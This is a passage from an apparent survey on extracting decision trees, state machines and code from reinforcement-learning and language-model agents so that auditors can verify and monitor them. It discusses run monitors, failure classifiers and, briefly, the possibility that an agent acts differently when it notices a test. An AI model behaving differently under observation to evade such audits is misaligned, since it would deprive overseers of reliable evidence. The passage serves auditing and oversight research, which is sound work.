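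That comparison dates from 2018, and tools for verifying networks have improved a great deal since then. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that verifiers that compute guaranteed bounds on a network's output scale better than exact solvers on reinforcement-learning tasks. Some verifiers also map the whole region of inputs that leads to an unsafe action. On a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to produce such a map, while PREMAP, an approximate method, covered 91% of the region in 13 seconds. On LunarLander, PREMAP covered 75% in 85 seconds.

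An auditor with a small network can therefore often check robustness on the network directly, without a tree. The same goes for any requirement about a single decision, such as never driving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Requirements about whole runs, such as never losing at Pong, are much harder to check, and Marzari and colleagues write that the field has no standard benchmarks for them. A small extracted program still has a clear advantage for these requirements.

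### A team of drones

The most ambitious recent attempt to use that advantage is Farooq and Iqbal's drone study from earlier sections, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Five simulated drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three fixed targets. Each drone sees targets only within two squares and can send one of 128 message codes to drones within eight squares. An episode lasts up to 200 steps.

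A tree built on the 14 numbers that a drone observes matched the network in only 78.2% of test cases, so Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features to replace those numbers. Fifteen spatial features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 89.4%. Another twenty features about messages raised it to 94.7%, and fifteen about the state of the task raised it to the 97.9% discussed earlier.

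They then translated the trees for PRISM, a *probabilistic model checker*. Z3 looks for a single run that breaks a rule, whereas PRISM calculates how probable such runs are. PRISM requires a finite number of states, so the translation uses only whole numbers. For example, the test "distance is at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance is at most 12". The model includes chance in both the drones' starting positions and their actions. At each leaf, the drone takes the tree's action with a probability equal to that leaf's accuracy on held-out data, which averages 94%, and otherwise takes a random action.

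Five drones together have far too many joint states to check. For collisions, Farooq and Iqbal checked each of the ten pairs separately and added up the results, using the fact that

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

This sum is never too low if each term is right. But the movements of two drones also depend on the other three, which the model replaces with random processes estimated from 1,000 recorded episodes. The full check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

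The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five about safety. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to see whether six of the results held for them:

| Requirement | Threshold | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
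| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | not given |
| Staying in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% | not given |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | **43.8%** | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Taking different roles | at least 75% | **68.8%** | not given |

The two failures are in bold. "Taking different roles" means that at some point one drone is more than twice as far from its target as another. The simulations confirm the other failure, since the networks also captured all the targets in fewer than half of the episodes. That result is odd, however, because the team passed another requirement, to capture at least three targets in at least 70% of episodes. There are only three targets, and both requirements have a limit of 200 steps, so as written they describe the same event and should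 have the same probability.

The three safety results that Farooq and Iqbal simulated differ from the tree model by at most 0.6 percentage points. They describe these differences as within the margin of error, but all six differences in their table exceed the margins, some slightly and others clearly. The differences are therefore probably real, though small in safety terms. The networks did better than the tree model in all six cases, as one would expect since the tree model adds random actions.

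PRISM's calculation is exact for the model that Farooq and Iqbal gave it. But the leaf error rates, the behaviour of the neighbouring drones and the match between tree and network are measurements, and they say that they do not claim a guaranteed upper limit on the risk. They are too optimistic about how far off the measurements could be. For seven drones, they calculate a worst-case error of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points and write that this leaves the total well below the 1% threshold, although the error alone is larger than that.

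The evidence about the networks themselves comes from the simulation, which produced about 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes. That puts the collision rate for random starts well under 1%, without using a tree. For a known type of accident that is not too rare, simulating the network is simpler and more convincing than checking a model of it. The tree is more useful for learning how collisions happen. Farooq and Iqbal suggest tracing the paths to the leaves where collisions are likely, which gives an auditor a fragment of 8 to 15 nodes to read instead of a tree with about 1,800 tests.

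### When a proof carries over to the network

Farooq and Iqbal also derive a limit on how much worse the network can be than its tree. If both start from the same state, their runs are identical until the first disagreement. The chance that only one of them has an accident is therefore no larger than the chance of any disagreement during the run, which gives

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε

where H is the number of steps and ε the rate of disagreement. For the drones, the last term is the 4.2 disagreements expected in a full episode, so the limit is a probability of over 400%. To guarantee a collision rate below 1% when the tree's rate is 0.3%, ε would have to be below 0.007/200, or about one disagreement in 28,000 steps. No tree discussed so far comes anywhere near that on a task of this difficulty.

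If the environment is small enough, an auditor can compare the program and network in every state, as *From Black Box to Executable Logic* does for the key-and-door puzzle. If the two always agree, whatever holds for the program also holds for the network, provided the network always takes its most likely action. If they don't, the auditor has a full list of the states where they differ. The paper's guarantee for that case limits only the lost return, which does not ensure safety. For the robot whose reward ignored flower beds, a disagreement about driving through one would not reduce the return. The calculation also becomes impractical beyond roughly 100,000 states.

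When features are continuous, the states cannot be checked one by one. The same paper proves that a program made of single-feature thresholds can match a network arbitrarily closely, and that disagreement falls in inverse proportion to the number of thresholds per feature. But if the network's decision boundary is slanted, halving the disagreement takes about 2^(d−1) times as many rules, where d is the number of features. This means 8 times as many for cart-pole, which has four features, and 64 times as many for Atari Pong, which has seven.

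An auditor can also prove that the tree and the network agree across a whole region at once. In an ordinary tree, each leaf covers a box, which is a range for every feature. The network verifier α,β-CROWN takes such boxes as input (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). An auditor could use it to check whether the network scores the leaf's action highest everywhere in the box. Let F be the network's score for that action minus its score for another. The verifier computes a linear function guaranteed to lie below F. If the lowest value of that function on the box is positive, the network scores the leaf's action above the other one everywhere there.

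Suppose there is one feature x between 0 and 1 and the linear function is 0.5x − 0.2. Its lowest value is −0.2, which neither proves nor disproves the property, so the verifier splits the box in two. The function is at least 0.05 when x is between 0.5 and 1, which proves the property for that half. The verifier then computes a tighter linear function for the other half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. The result for a box is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

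A simpler method, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes for learned safety functions, checks a condition at one point and extends the result to a ball around it. This works if the condition holds with some margin at that point and there is a known limit on how fast the function can change. The same reasoning applies to actions. If the network scores "brake" 0.6 above any other action, and this lead can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, "brake" still scores highest everywhere within 0.3 units. But covering seven features that each range over 30 units with cells 0.6 wide would take 50⁷ points, or nearly 800 billion.

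No method will prove that the tree and the network agree everywhere, because the network's boundaries are slanted or curved and the tree's are made of right angles, so thin strips where they differ will remain. The auditor can handle these by letting the solver choose any action inside the strips and restricting it to the tree's action elsewhere. If the requirement still holds, it holds for the network too, because the solver has covered everything the network could do. If the strips are wide, this freedom will produce counterexamples that the network would never follow, so each one has to be tested on the network.

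For toy Pong, with 16 leaves and five features, such a proof looks feasible. It looks harder for the drone networks because they have memory and exchange messages. Marzari and colleagues list both agents with memory and teams of agents among the open problems.

The strongest recent result on agents with memory still has the same gap. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small neural controllers to do arithmetic by moving over a grid and reading and writing symbols. Controllers trained on 25 recorded examples of binary addition, with numbers of up to three digits, went on to add numbers with 5,000 digits. The researchers extracted a discrete program from each controller and proved that it carries out the intended procedure for inputs of any length. The proof extends to the neural controller only under assumptions about its numerical stability,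 which they support with experiments but do not prove.

### Running the program itself

The other way to close the gap is to deploy the program itself, so that the proof applies to the policy in use. This may reduce performance, as it did for Roth and colleagues' person-following robot. As a compromise, the network can control the agent except when its next action would take the agent out of the region that the proof covers, in which case a verified program takes over. Vasic and colleagues cite earlier work that combines a network and a program in this way.

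Deploying the program itself removes any doubt about whether it faithfully imitates the learned policy, but a proof still covers only the properties someone thought to specify. Siboni and colleagues used Z3 to check all 174 steel-rolling controllers that their language model wrote. It proved three safety properties for every controller: it never rolls the steel thinner than the target, never exceeds the permitted reduction in one pass, and never commands a negative reduction. Auditing a controller took a median of 0.05 seconds.

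The best controller nevertheless got stuck in 5 of 42 unusual test cases. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm. That left 3.400015 mm to remove, 0.000015 mm more than the mill allowed in one pass. The rule for the final pass therefore did not apply, and another rule set a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions under 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same thickness and the controller repeated the same action until the episode ended. It still satisfied every safety property, because leaving the slab unchanged cannot make the steel too thin. Siboni and colleagues note that a one-line requirement to make progress would have caught the fault.

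The properties also concerned the controller's requests, not their physical effects. On 81 ordinary test cases, the same controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while a simple hand-written controller exceeded them 4 times.

Finally, the tool that produces a proof can itself have bugs. An early version of Siboni and colleagues' translator kept outdated values for code that it could not translate. For 63 controllers, the resulting formula contained a constant reduction, so Z3 "proved" that they never choose a smaller reduction for a thicker slab. After the fix, Z3 could not decide this property for any of the 174 controllers, and ordinary testing found 13 that violate it. An auditor can guard against such errors by planting a known fault in a program and checking that the solver finds it.

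## Extracting state machines from agents with memory and from language-model agents

Most of the programs described so far choose an action from the current observation alone. An agent with memory can act differently in two situations that look the same, and a decision tree over the current observation cannot describe that.

Suppose a lamp flashes at the start of each run in the corridor, green if the coin is at the right-hand end and red if it is at the left-hand end, and the agent can't see the coin. After the flash, the lamp stays dark. On square 3 with a dark lamp, the agent sometimes goes right and sometimes left. The tree gets the same input each time, so if both colours are equally common, its predictions on that square are wrong half the time. Its predictions on the other squares are right, because the agent's position there shows which colour it saw. An agent on square 4, for example,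 must have seen green. The tree will therefore contain the rule "on square 4, go right", and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent chooses its direction based on its position.

Adding the previous observation to the feature list would solve this small example, but not one in which the lamp flashed fifty steps earlier. A state machine can keep the colour for as long as necessary:

```
START:      wait        green -> RIGHTWARD, red -> LEFTWARD
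RIGHTWARD:  step right  anything -> RIGHTWARD
LEFTWARD:   step left   anything -> LEFTWARD
```

This is a *Moore machine*, which has a finite set of states, an action for each state, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the latest observation. If the machine is small, an auditor can work out what information each state stores.

### Compressing a network's memory

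A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its memory vector, from one step to the next. At each step it updates the vector using the latest observation and uses the vector to choose an action. The numbers vary continuously, so the network has no ready-made set of discrete states.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, produced such a list by rounding. They recorded a trained network's memory vectors and used them to train an autoencoder, which is a pair of small networks. One turns the vector into a code in which each position can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the other rebuilds the vector from the code. A second autoencoder does the same for the observations.

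The researchers then inserted both autoencoders into the original network, so that its observations and memory each pass through a code. If this changed the network's behaviour, they trained the modified network to match the original's action probabilities. Then they ran the network, treated each distinct memory code as a state, and recorded which state followed which. A code with 64 positions allows 3⁶⁴ states, but a Pong agent used only about 380, which a standard algorithm for shrinking state machines reduced to three.

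On three artificial tasks where the researchers knew the correct machine, the method recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 attempts. One task required only the current observation, one only counting steps, and one both.

The same three patterns appeared among agents for six Atari games. In Bowling and Freeway, every observation received the same code, so the machines' actions do not depend on the screen. The Freeway agent presses "up" at every step, which a list of its actions would also show. The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is harder to notice by watching. The Pong machine has one state for each action, and the latest observation alone determines the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that this agent needs no memory. The agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations.

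In Breakout, the extraction introduced a fault. The original network scored 773, but the versions with codes scored between 377 and 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press "fire" to continue, and the modified network never did. This moment is so rare in the recordings that the autoencoders reproduced it badly. An auditor who had only the extracted state machine would wrongly report that the original agent stalls after the first board.

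### A second look at the Atari agents

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers questioned how much these small machines explain. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that screens with quite different meanings led to the same state in the three-state Pong machine. The shrinking algorithm preserves the machine's recorded behaviour, but it doesn't group states the way a person would.

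Before shrinking, one Pong machine had 373 states and 372 observation codes, which makes almost 139,000 possible pairs. Probably only a few hundred of these pairs ever occurred, and the shrinking algorithm can fill in the rest arbitrarily. If nearly every moment of the game has its own observation code, a table from codes to actions will reproduce the game, regardless of what the network remembers. The three-state machine is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use memory.

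Danesh and colleagues simplified the drawing of the large machine without changing the machine itself. They replaced each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. This left the *decision points*, the states where the next state depends on the observation.

In Pong, one decision point remained. The agent wins every point with much the same shot, and at the start of each round it enters one of three loops. Two screens that led to different loops looked almost identical. The researchers compared them pixel by pixel and traced the difference to the ball's starting position, which differs very slightly between odd and even rounds.

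They suspected that such a choice made no difference to the game, and tested this by pruning. They removed the branches one at a time, beginning with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score held up, the branch stayed out. These are some of the results:

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score | Score after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
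| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180 | 172 |

In all seven Atari games tested, no decision points remained. A fixed list of button presses, played without looking at the screen, scored as well as the agent. This result corrects the earlier account of Pong, in which the agent reacts to each screen.

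The result depends on the games being deterministic. A fixed list of moves can replace any policy in such a game, as Danesh and colleagues acknowledge. Pruning therefore shows that the agent didn't need the screen to get its score, but not what the network would do if the ball came from somewhere else. An auditor can test this by delaying the start of the game by a random number of frames and running the original network. If the network has only memorised a sequence of moves, its score should fall sharply.

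The size of the codes matters too. With shorter codes, the Pong machine had no decision points even before pruning, so an auditor who tried only one size might have missed the odd-and-even habit.

The machine extracted for Cart-pole, where the starting position is random, is readable. It has one state that pushes left and one that pushes right, and it switches from left to right when the pole's speed passes a threshold. For LunarLander, pruning removed few decision points, so the agent does depend on what it observes, but a machine with 184 decision points is too large to read. Shrinking that machine to 41 states lowered its average score from 180 to 165, presumably because the agent encountered some of the gaps that the algorithm had filled in.

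The method failed on Atari games with added randomness because different episodes passed through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the rounding may be too crude, or that the network may have memorised many separate sequences and follow whichever is closest.

A solver can also check properties of a small state machine, as it can for the trees in the previous section. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) adapts the autoencoder method to allow this. The method builds the machine from simulated runs, so a proof about the machine, like a proof about an extracted tree, may not hold for the original policy.

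### Learning a machine by asking questions

The rounding method chooses its codes before anyone knows which differences in memory matter. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, add a state only when the network's outputs require one. They worked with recurrent networks that accept or reject strings of characters. These networks are not agents, but they have the same kind of memory.

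Their method uses L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* uses two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed machine accepts the same strings as the network and, if not, requests a string on which they differ.

Suppose the network should accept strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. L\* tests whether "(" and "((" lead to the same state by adding the same ending to both. When that ending is one closing bracket, the network accepts "()" and rejects "(()". The answers differ, so the two beginnings must lead to different states. Once L\* has a machine that fits all the answers so far, it makes an equivalence query.

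Membership queries are easy, since the network only has to read the string. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough machine by dividing the space of memory vectors into regions. When the two machines classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on it. If the L\* machine's answer differs from the network's, the string is a counterexample, and L\* adds states. If the rough machine's answer differs, they split one of its regions in two and continue the comparison.

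They trained a network on about 44,600 strings of letters and brackets, with brackets nested up to 11 deep, until it classified every one correctly. During extraction, each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted machine. The method then took about 11 seconds to find a string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepts. Random testing with a limit of 400 seconds produced only two counterexamples, and the network had classified both correctly.

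Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The method quickly found that the network accepts "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. The training and test strings came from the same generator, which could not produce an address shorter than nine characters. Strings as short as these three were probably rare in the test, which would explain why it did not reveal the error.

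The email extraction never produced a useful program. After three minutes it had a machine with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. The counterexamples are still valid, and an auditor can use them without the machine, because each is a string that the researchers ran through the network. A suspicious rule in an extracted tree, by contrast, may come from the fitting rather than from the policy.

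The method can also stop too early, because two machines can agree and both be wrong. In one of 54 experiments on networks trained with small random machines, the extraction stopped at two states for this reason. In 36 of the 54, it recovered the exact machine used to produce the training data.

Using queries on an agent takes more work. Koul and colleagues point out that methods for accept-or-reject networks have to be extended to machines that output actions. The observations also have to come from a short list, and the sequences have to be ones that can occur in the agent's environment. A counterexample in which the ball jumps across the screen between two frames would show how the network responds to that input, but not how it behaves in play.

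### State machines from the traces of language-model agents

A language-model agent does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and reading the results. Its memory is usually the full text of the session, which the software passes back to the model at every step. Auditors often have no access to the model's internal numbers, so researchers have worked from recorded sessions, or *traces*.

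Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, extracted machines from twelve public datasets, with between 184 and 8,337 traces each. The agents in them fix software, browse the web, operate a desktop or serve customers. The method has three steps:

1. Replace each message with a short label, such as the name of the tool it calls.
2. Create one state for each label, and draw an arrow from one state to another if the second label ever follows the first.
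3. Delete arrows that occurred only once, unless a state has no other way out.

A trace that runs "user, search, edit, search, execute" gives a machine with a loop between "search" and "edit". The machines had between 7 and 43 states, and each took a fraction of a second to build. Cho and colleagues measured how much of each new trace a machine could follow and got at least 99.7% on every dataset. The machines also rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose steps had been shuffled.

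Each state in these machines records only the latest label, so they have the same limitation as the tree in the corridor. They can't express the rule "issue a refund only if the agent checked the customer's identity earlier" unless the check comes immediately before the refund. Cho and colleagues ran a related test by deleting one step from genuine traces. On the customer-service tasks, 20% to 39% of the altered traces still fitted the machine. An auditor looking for skipped checks would need a machine whose states record earlier steps in the session.

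### Predicting which runs fail

Whether a trace fit the machine did not help predict whether the run would fail. Cho and colleagues therefore calculated how often each run visited each state, how long its messages were in that state, how many errors occurred, and how unusual its transitions were. A classifier trained on these figures reached an AUC of 0.94 on telecom customer service and 0.80 on SWE-agent, a coding agent. Simpler statistics about each trace gave 0.72 for the coding agent. The machine helps by showing where in the task the errors and long messages occur, but much of this information comes from the traces rather than the machine's transitions.

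They also built a monitor that stops a coding run early if it seems to be failing. On average, it made its decision after about a third of the run, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise and would have caught every failure. A stricter rule, which flags only highly repetitive runs, looks more useful. Of the runs it flagged, 95.6% failed, and it caught 45% of all failures.

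### One machine for four models

Three of the datasets, all from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, contain traces from four language models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) doing the same tasks. One machine built from all the traces could follow every model's traces completely. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine more than the language model does.

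The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the combined machine contains nearly every arrow that any of the four models produced. A better test is to build the machine from one model's traces and replay another model's traces on it. In that test, the fit was 96.2% for airline tasks, 97.2% for retail and 99.0% for telecom, which still supports the conclusion.

In the retail tasks, the tool's reply follows every request for a customer's order details. The arrow for this step in the diagram describes the software, and any model would produce it. Auditors could easily mistake a diagram full of such arrows for a description of how the model makes decisions. On these benchmarks, successful and failed runs gave machines with the same arrows, so an auditor could not have told a good agent from a bad one by its diagram.

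The models do differ in how often they take each arrow. A failure predictor trained on one model's runs had an average AUC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on the others, so part of what it learned was specific to the model. An auditor should therefore run at least two models with the same tools, set aside the arrows they share, and compare the frequencies where the paths divide. The auditor should also check the contents of the messages separately, because refunds of $10 and $10,000 have the same label.

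### Strategies of a security-testing agent

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, in 20 runs on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines. A language model sorted the agent's commands and their results into categories. A learning algorithm then merged points in the runs into a single state if what happened next was similar. The same category can therefore belong to two states if the agent behaves differently afterwards. The arrows between states carry probabilities, so the result is a *Markov chain*.

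The chains showed that the agent often issued malformed commands after one type of observation. In one scenario, it also kept exploring about 70% of the time after it had the information it needed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that they don't know exactly why it did this.

With 20 runs per machine, many of the probabilities come from only a few cases. The same language model drove the agent and sorted its steps, so the sorting could have missed the model's own oddities. Smaller models succeeded more often when the software used a chain to suggest their next step, which is some evidence that the chains capture real patterns.

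The full chains can be large, and the researchers shortened two of them, from 57 and 41 states to seven each. They warn that shortening a chain can hide important steps. In one of the two examples, a step that mattered for success was merged into a group and no longer appeared separately.

### Programs that replace the agent's memory

*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's memory readable by having a short Python program maintain it. After each step, the program updates a summary of the session using the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. The agent's language model sees the task and this summary, but not the full history. The researchers had a language model propose and revise such programs, and kept those that shortened the summary without lowering the agent's success rate. The programs cut the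 model's input by up to 71% in simulated household tasks and up to 57% in simulated science experiments, without a detectable loss of success.

These programs don't reveal what the original agent remembered. The researchers selected them for success at the task rather than for matching the agent's choices. They consider matching too strict a requirement when a task has many good solutions. A program is more useful to an auditor if the agent always runs with it. If the program discards a customer's nationality, for example, later decisions can depend on it only through other information that the summary keeps. The auditor still can't see how the language model chooses an action from the summary.

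### Python that imitates a model's answers

A language model can also be studied on its own, without tools or a session. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford project, Tey and Jiang trained a small code-writing model to look at 100 inputs and outputs and write a Python function that reproduces them. The reward was the share of cases the function got right.

They report perfect or near-perfect recovery on 9 of 11 tasks. The hidden functions were known Python programs, such as one that names a type of triangle, rather than the behaviour of a language model, so they could check the answers exactly. Five of the recovered functions matched the originals on every test case, but the nine must include two that matched on only 87% and 88% of cases. On the hardest task, converting marks to grades, the recovered code matched on 52% of cases because it had the right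 structure but the wrong thresholds.

In a harder version, another model had to choose its own test inputs over at most five rounds. Training raised its average from 28% to 61%, and it learned to try edge cases such as zero and empty lists. The average was 91% when the examples were supplied in advance, so choosing good test inputs seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

Tey and Jiang then tried two real behaviours of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the first, they gave it the price, size and distance from a school of various houses and asked whether to buy. This function matched 87% of its answers:

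```
if cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2:
    return 'yes'
else:
    return 'no'
```

An auditor should question the last comparison. The function recommends a house only if it is *more* than 0.2 from the school, while many buyers would want to be closer. The model may have an odd preference, or the comparison may be an accident of the 100 examples. Asking the model about the same house at several distances would show which. The auditor should also compare the 87% with a baseline, such as the score of a function that always returns "no".

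For the second behaviour, they asked the model to pick its favourite of two numbers. The extracted function always returns the second number and matched 72% of the model's answers. Tey and Jiang interpret this as a bias towards the most recent option. Presenting each pair in both orders would be an easy way to confirm this.

They caution that such code explains a model's behaviour but not its inner workings. They suggest that researchers who study the network's internals use the code as a hypothesis. Like an extracted tree, the code may also stop matching the model on inputs unlike those used to produce it.

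### Flaws found and flaws still only proposed

The clearest flaw these methods have found in a language-model agent is a coding agent's tendency to get stuck. In the traces that Cho and colleagues analysed, failed SWE-agent runs contained more than twice as many loops as successful ones. About 44% of the failures were long runs that kept returning to the same few steps and often ended in the middle of an edit. Most of the other failures were short runs in which the agent submitted an answer that didn't work.

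Another apparent difference between successful and failed coding runs is less convincing. Successful runs used 9 of the machine's 25 states, while failed runs used all 25, and the researchers describe the failures as chaotic exploration. Failed runs were about five times as common, so rare states had more chances to appear among them. Most of the extra states were also unusual forms of tool output, which need not reflect the agent's decisions.

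The stuck coding agent, the security agent's wasted steps and Gemini's preference for the second number are useful findings about inefficiency and bias. None of these studies used an extracted program to discover that an agent was pursuing a hidden goal, evading a rule or deceiving its user. The closest result is a classifier that separated safe from unsafe runs in a safety benchmark with an AUC of 0.89. It learned from runs already labelled safe or unsafe, so it may not recognise a new kind of unsafe behaviour.

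Several other uses remain proposals. Cho and colleagues suggest using their state machines to audit safety and to detect changes in a deployed agent's behaviour. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions of an agent, checking the chains with a probabilistic model checker, and monitoring for departures from expected behaviour. They also plan to test whether people can understand the chains and use them to identify failures.

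These studies also didn't confirm their findings with an intervention test, though one would often be simple. An auditor can take a recorded session up to the point where the coding agent begins to loop, change the last error message, and let the agent continue from there twenty times. The auditor can then continue the unchanged session from the same point another twenty times for comparison. If the agent escapes the loop much more often with the new message, the old message contributed to the loop, unless the agent behaved differently because it noticed the test.

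## Flaws the method misses and flaws it invents

An extracted program can omit faults that the original agent has and include faults that it doesn't. Both kinds of error have several causes, each of which leaves different traces.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

Suppose a condition holds in a share p of the states an agent encounters, and an auditor records n of those states. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of them meets the condition is

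(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

INTERPRETER's usual ten rounds of 10,000 steps produce 100,000 states. For that many samples, the formula gives:

| Condition occurs once in | Expected examples | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 10 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 steps | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.1 | 90% |

The recordings usually don't include a condition that occurs once in a million decisions, so the extracted program can't have learned a rule about it. The auditor would need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing the condition even once. Yet an agent that makes ten decisions a second would meet it about once every 28 hours on average.

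A condition that occurs once in 10,000 steps gives about ten examples in 100,000 steps. A small tree will rarely have a branch for them, because a branch elsewhere usually corrects hundreds of mistakes. A tree that gets only those ten wrong still agrees with the agent 99.99% of the time. VIPER's weights can help if the reward reflects the danger of those states. With a weight of 80 for the ten states and 2 for all the others, their share of the training data rises from 0.01% to 0.4%. If the reward doesn't reflect the danger, their share may even fall.

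Real recordings are less informative than the formula suggests, because neighbouring steps resemble each other. Suppose the condition still holds in one step out of 10,000, but in stretches of 20 steps at a time. Then 100,000 steps contain half a stretch on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 61%. Also, only DAgger's first round records the original agent's own play, so a condition that arises only on that agent's route has 10,000 chances to appear in INTERPRETER's data instead of 100,000.

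The best way to catch flaws that appear only in rare conditions is targeted sampling, which starts runs in those conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. A thousand runs that begin with a child behind a parked van show far more about that situation than a million ordinary steps. The auditor should count the records from these runs separately at each leaf, because including them would make the condition look more common than it is.

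Targeted sampling covers only conditions that somebody thought of. It also needs many more samples when a fault requires several conditions at once. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as "raining" or "battery low", there are 760 ways to set two of them and 9,120 ways to set three, which a simulator can easily cover, but more than a million ways to set all 20.

### Exceptions that a small program drops

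A limit on the number of leaves makes the fitting procedure choose which behaviour to describe, and it describes the common behaviour first. Suppose a driving agent usually coasts, and six possible tests would correct these numbers of mistakes in 100,000 records:

| Test | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|
| Red light ahead | 6,000 |
| Car in front braking | 2,000 |
| Sharp bend | 700 |
| New speed limit | 300 |
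| Roadworks | 90 |
| Pedestrian behind a parked van | 10 |

A tree limited to four tests keeps the first four and agrees with the agent on 99.9% of the records. It leaves out the test for the pedestrian, so if the agent accelerates in those ten states, the tree doesn't show the fault.

Faults are often exceptions like this one. An agent that handled red lights badly would have scored badly in training, and someone would probably have noticed. A fault that affects ten states in 100,000 lowers the reward so little that training may never remove it. Faulty rewards, however, can produce bad behaviour that is common.

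A larger program can hold more exceptions. With a limit on leaves, CART adds the most useful test first, so refitting it to the same records with a higher limit keeps the old tests and adds new ones. The auditor can raise the limit from 16 leaves to 32 and then 64, reading only the new branches each time.

Larger programs take longer to read and check. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the robustness check took under 3 seconds on VIPER's Pong tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the much larger tree that DAgger needed to play equally well. Adding nodes may also not be enough. For Tennis, Kohler and colleagues got further with two small programs and one test that chooses between them based on whether the player is above or below the opponent on the screen.

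The auditor can also keep the small program and fit a second tree to its disagreements with the agent, as described earlier, but must first balance the data. With 10 disagreements and 99,990 agreements, a small tree will predict "same" everywhere. Counting each disagreement 9,999 times gives both groups equal weight, and the second tree might then return "different when a pedestrian is behind a parked van". With only ten examples, that rule might also be a coincidence, so the auditor should collect fresh examples before relying on it. This method can't find an exception that the recordings don't contain, or one that depends on a missing feature.

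### States the recordings never reached

Readers can't tell from an extracted tree which of its answers are based on evidence. In one of the Space Invaders variants that Blüml and colleagues created, the protective shields stand 1 or 3 pixels further to the right, a change that players often don't notice. The shields never move sideways in the ordinary game, so INTERPRETER would remove their horizontal position from the feature list as a constant. The extracted program would choose the same actions wherever the shields stood. A reader could take this as evidence that the agent ignores the shields' position, although nobody has tested that.

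Randomness in the game makes the recordings cover somewhat more states. Blüml and colleagues used a setting in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out its new choice. This pushes the agent off its usual route into nearby states, but it never moves the shields.

The auditor can make the gaps visible by writing the number of records and the range of each important feature beside every leaf:

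```
if ball.y - player.y > 0:
    return "DOWN"    # 41,200 records, ball speed 2 to 4
```

At a ball speed of 7, this program still returns "DOWN", but the note marks the answer as a guess. Ranges don't reveal unfamiliar combinations of values, though. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle each reach almost every height, but they are rarely at very different heights at once.

Adversarial search automatically looks for states where the program and the network disagree. It starts from a state in which both choose the same action, and measures how much higher the network scores that action than any other. It then repeatedly changes one feature slightly, keeping the change if this lead shrinks. If the lead falls from 4 to 3, then to 1.5, and finally below zero, the search has found a disagreement. The auditor can then judge whether the network's choice is a fault.

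The search depends on the lead shrinking gradually. If the network behaves normally right up to a sharp boundary, small changes don't reveal what happens beyond it. The search can also produce impossible states, such as a ball inside a wall. Most of these can be avoided by changing only the starting conditions and then running the game forward, but this takes many more simulated steps.

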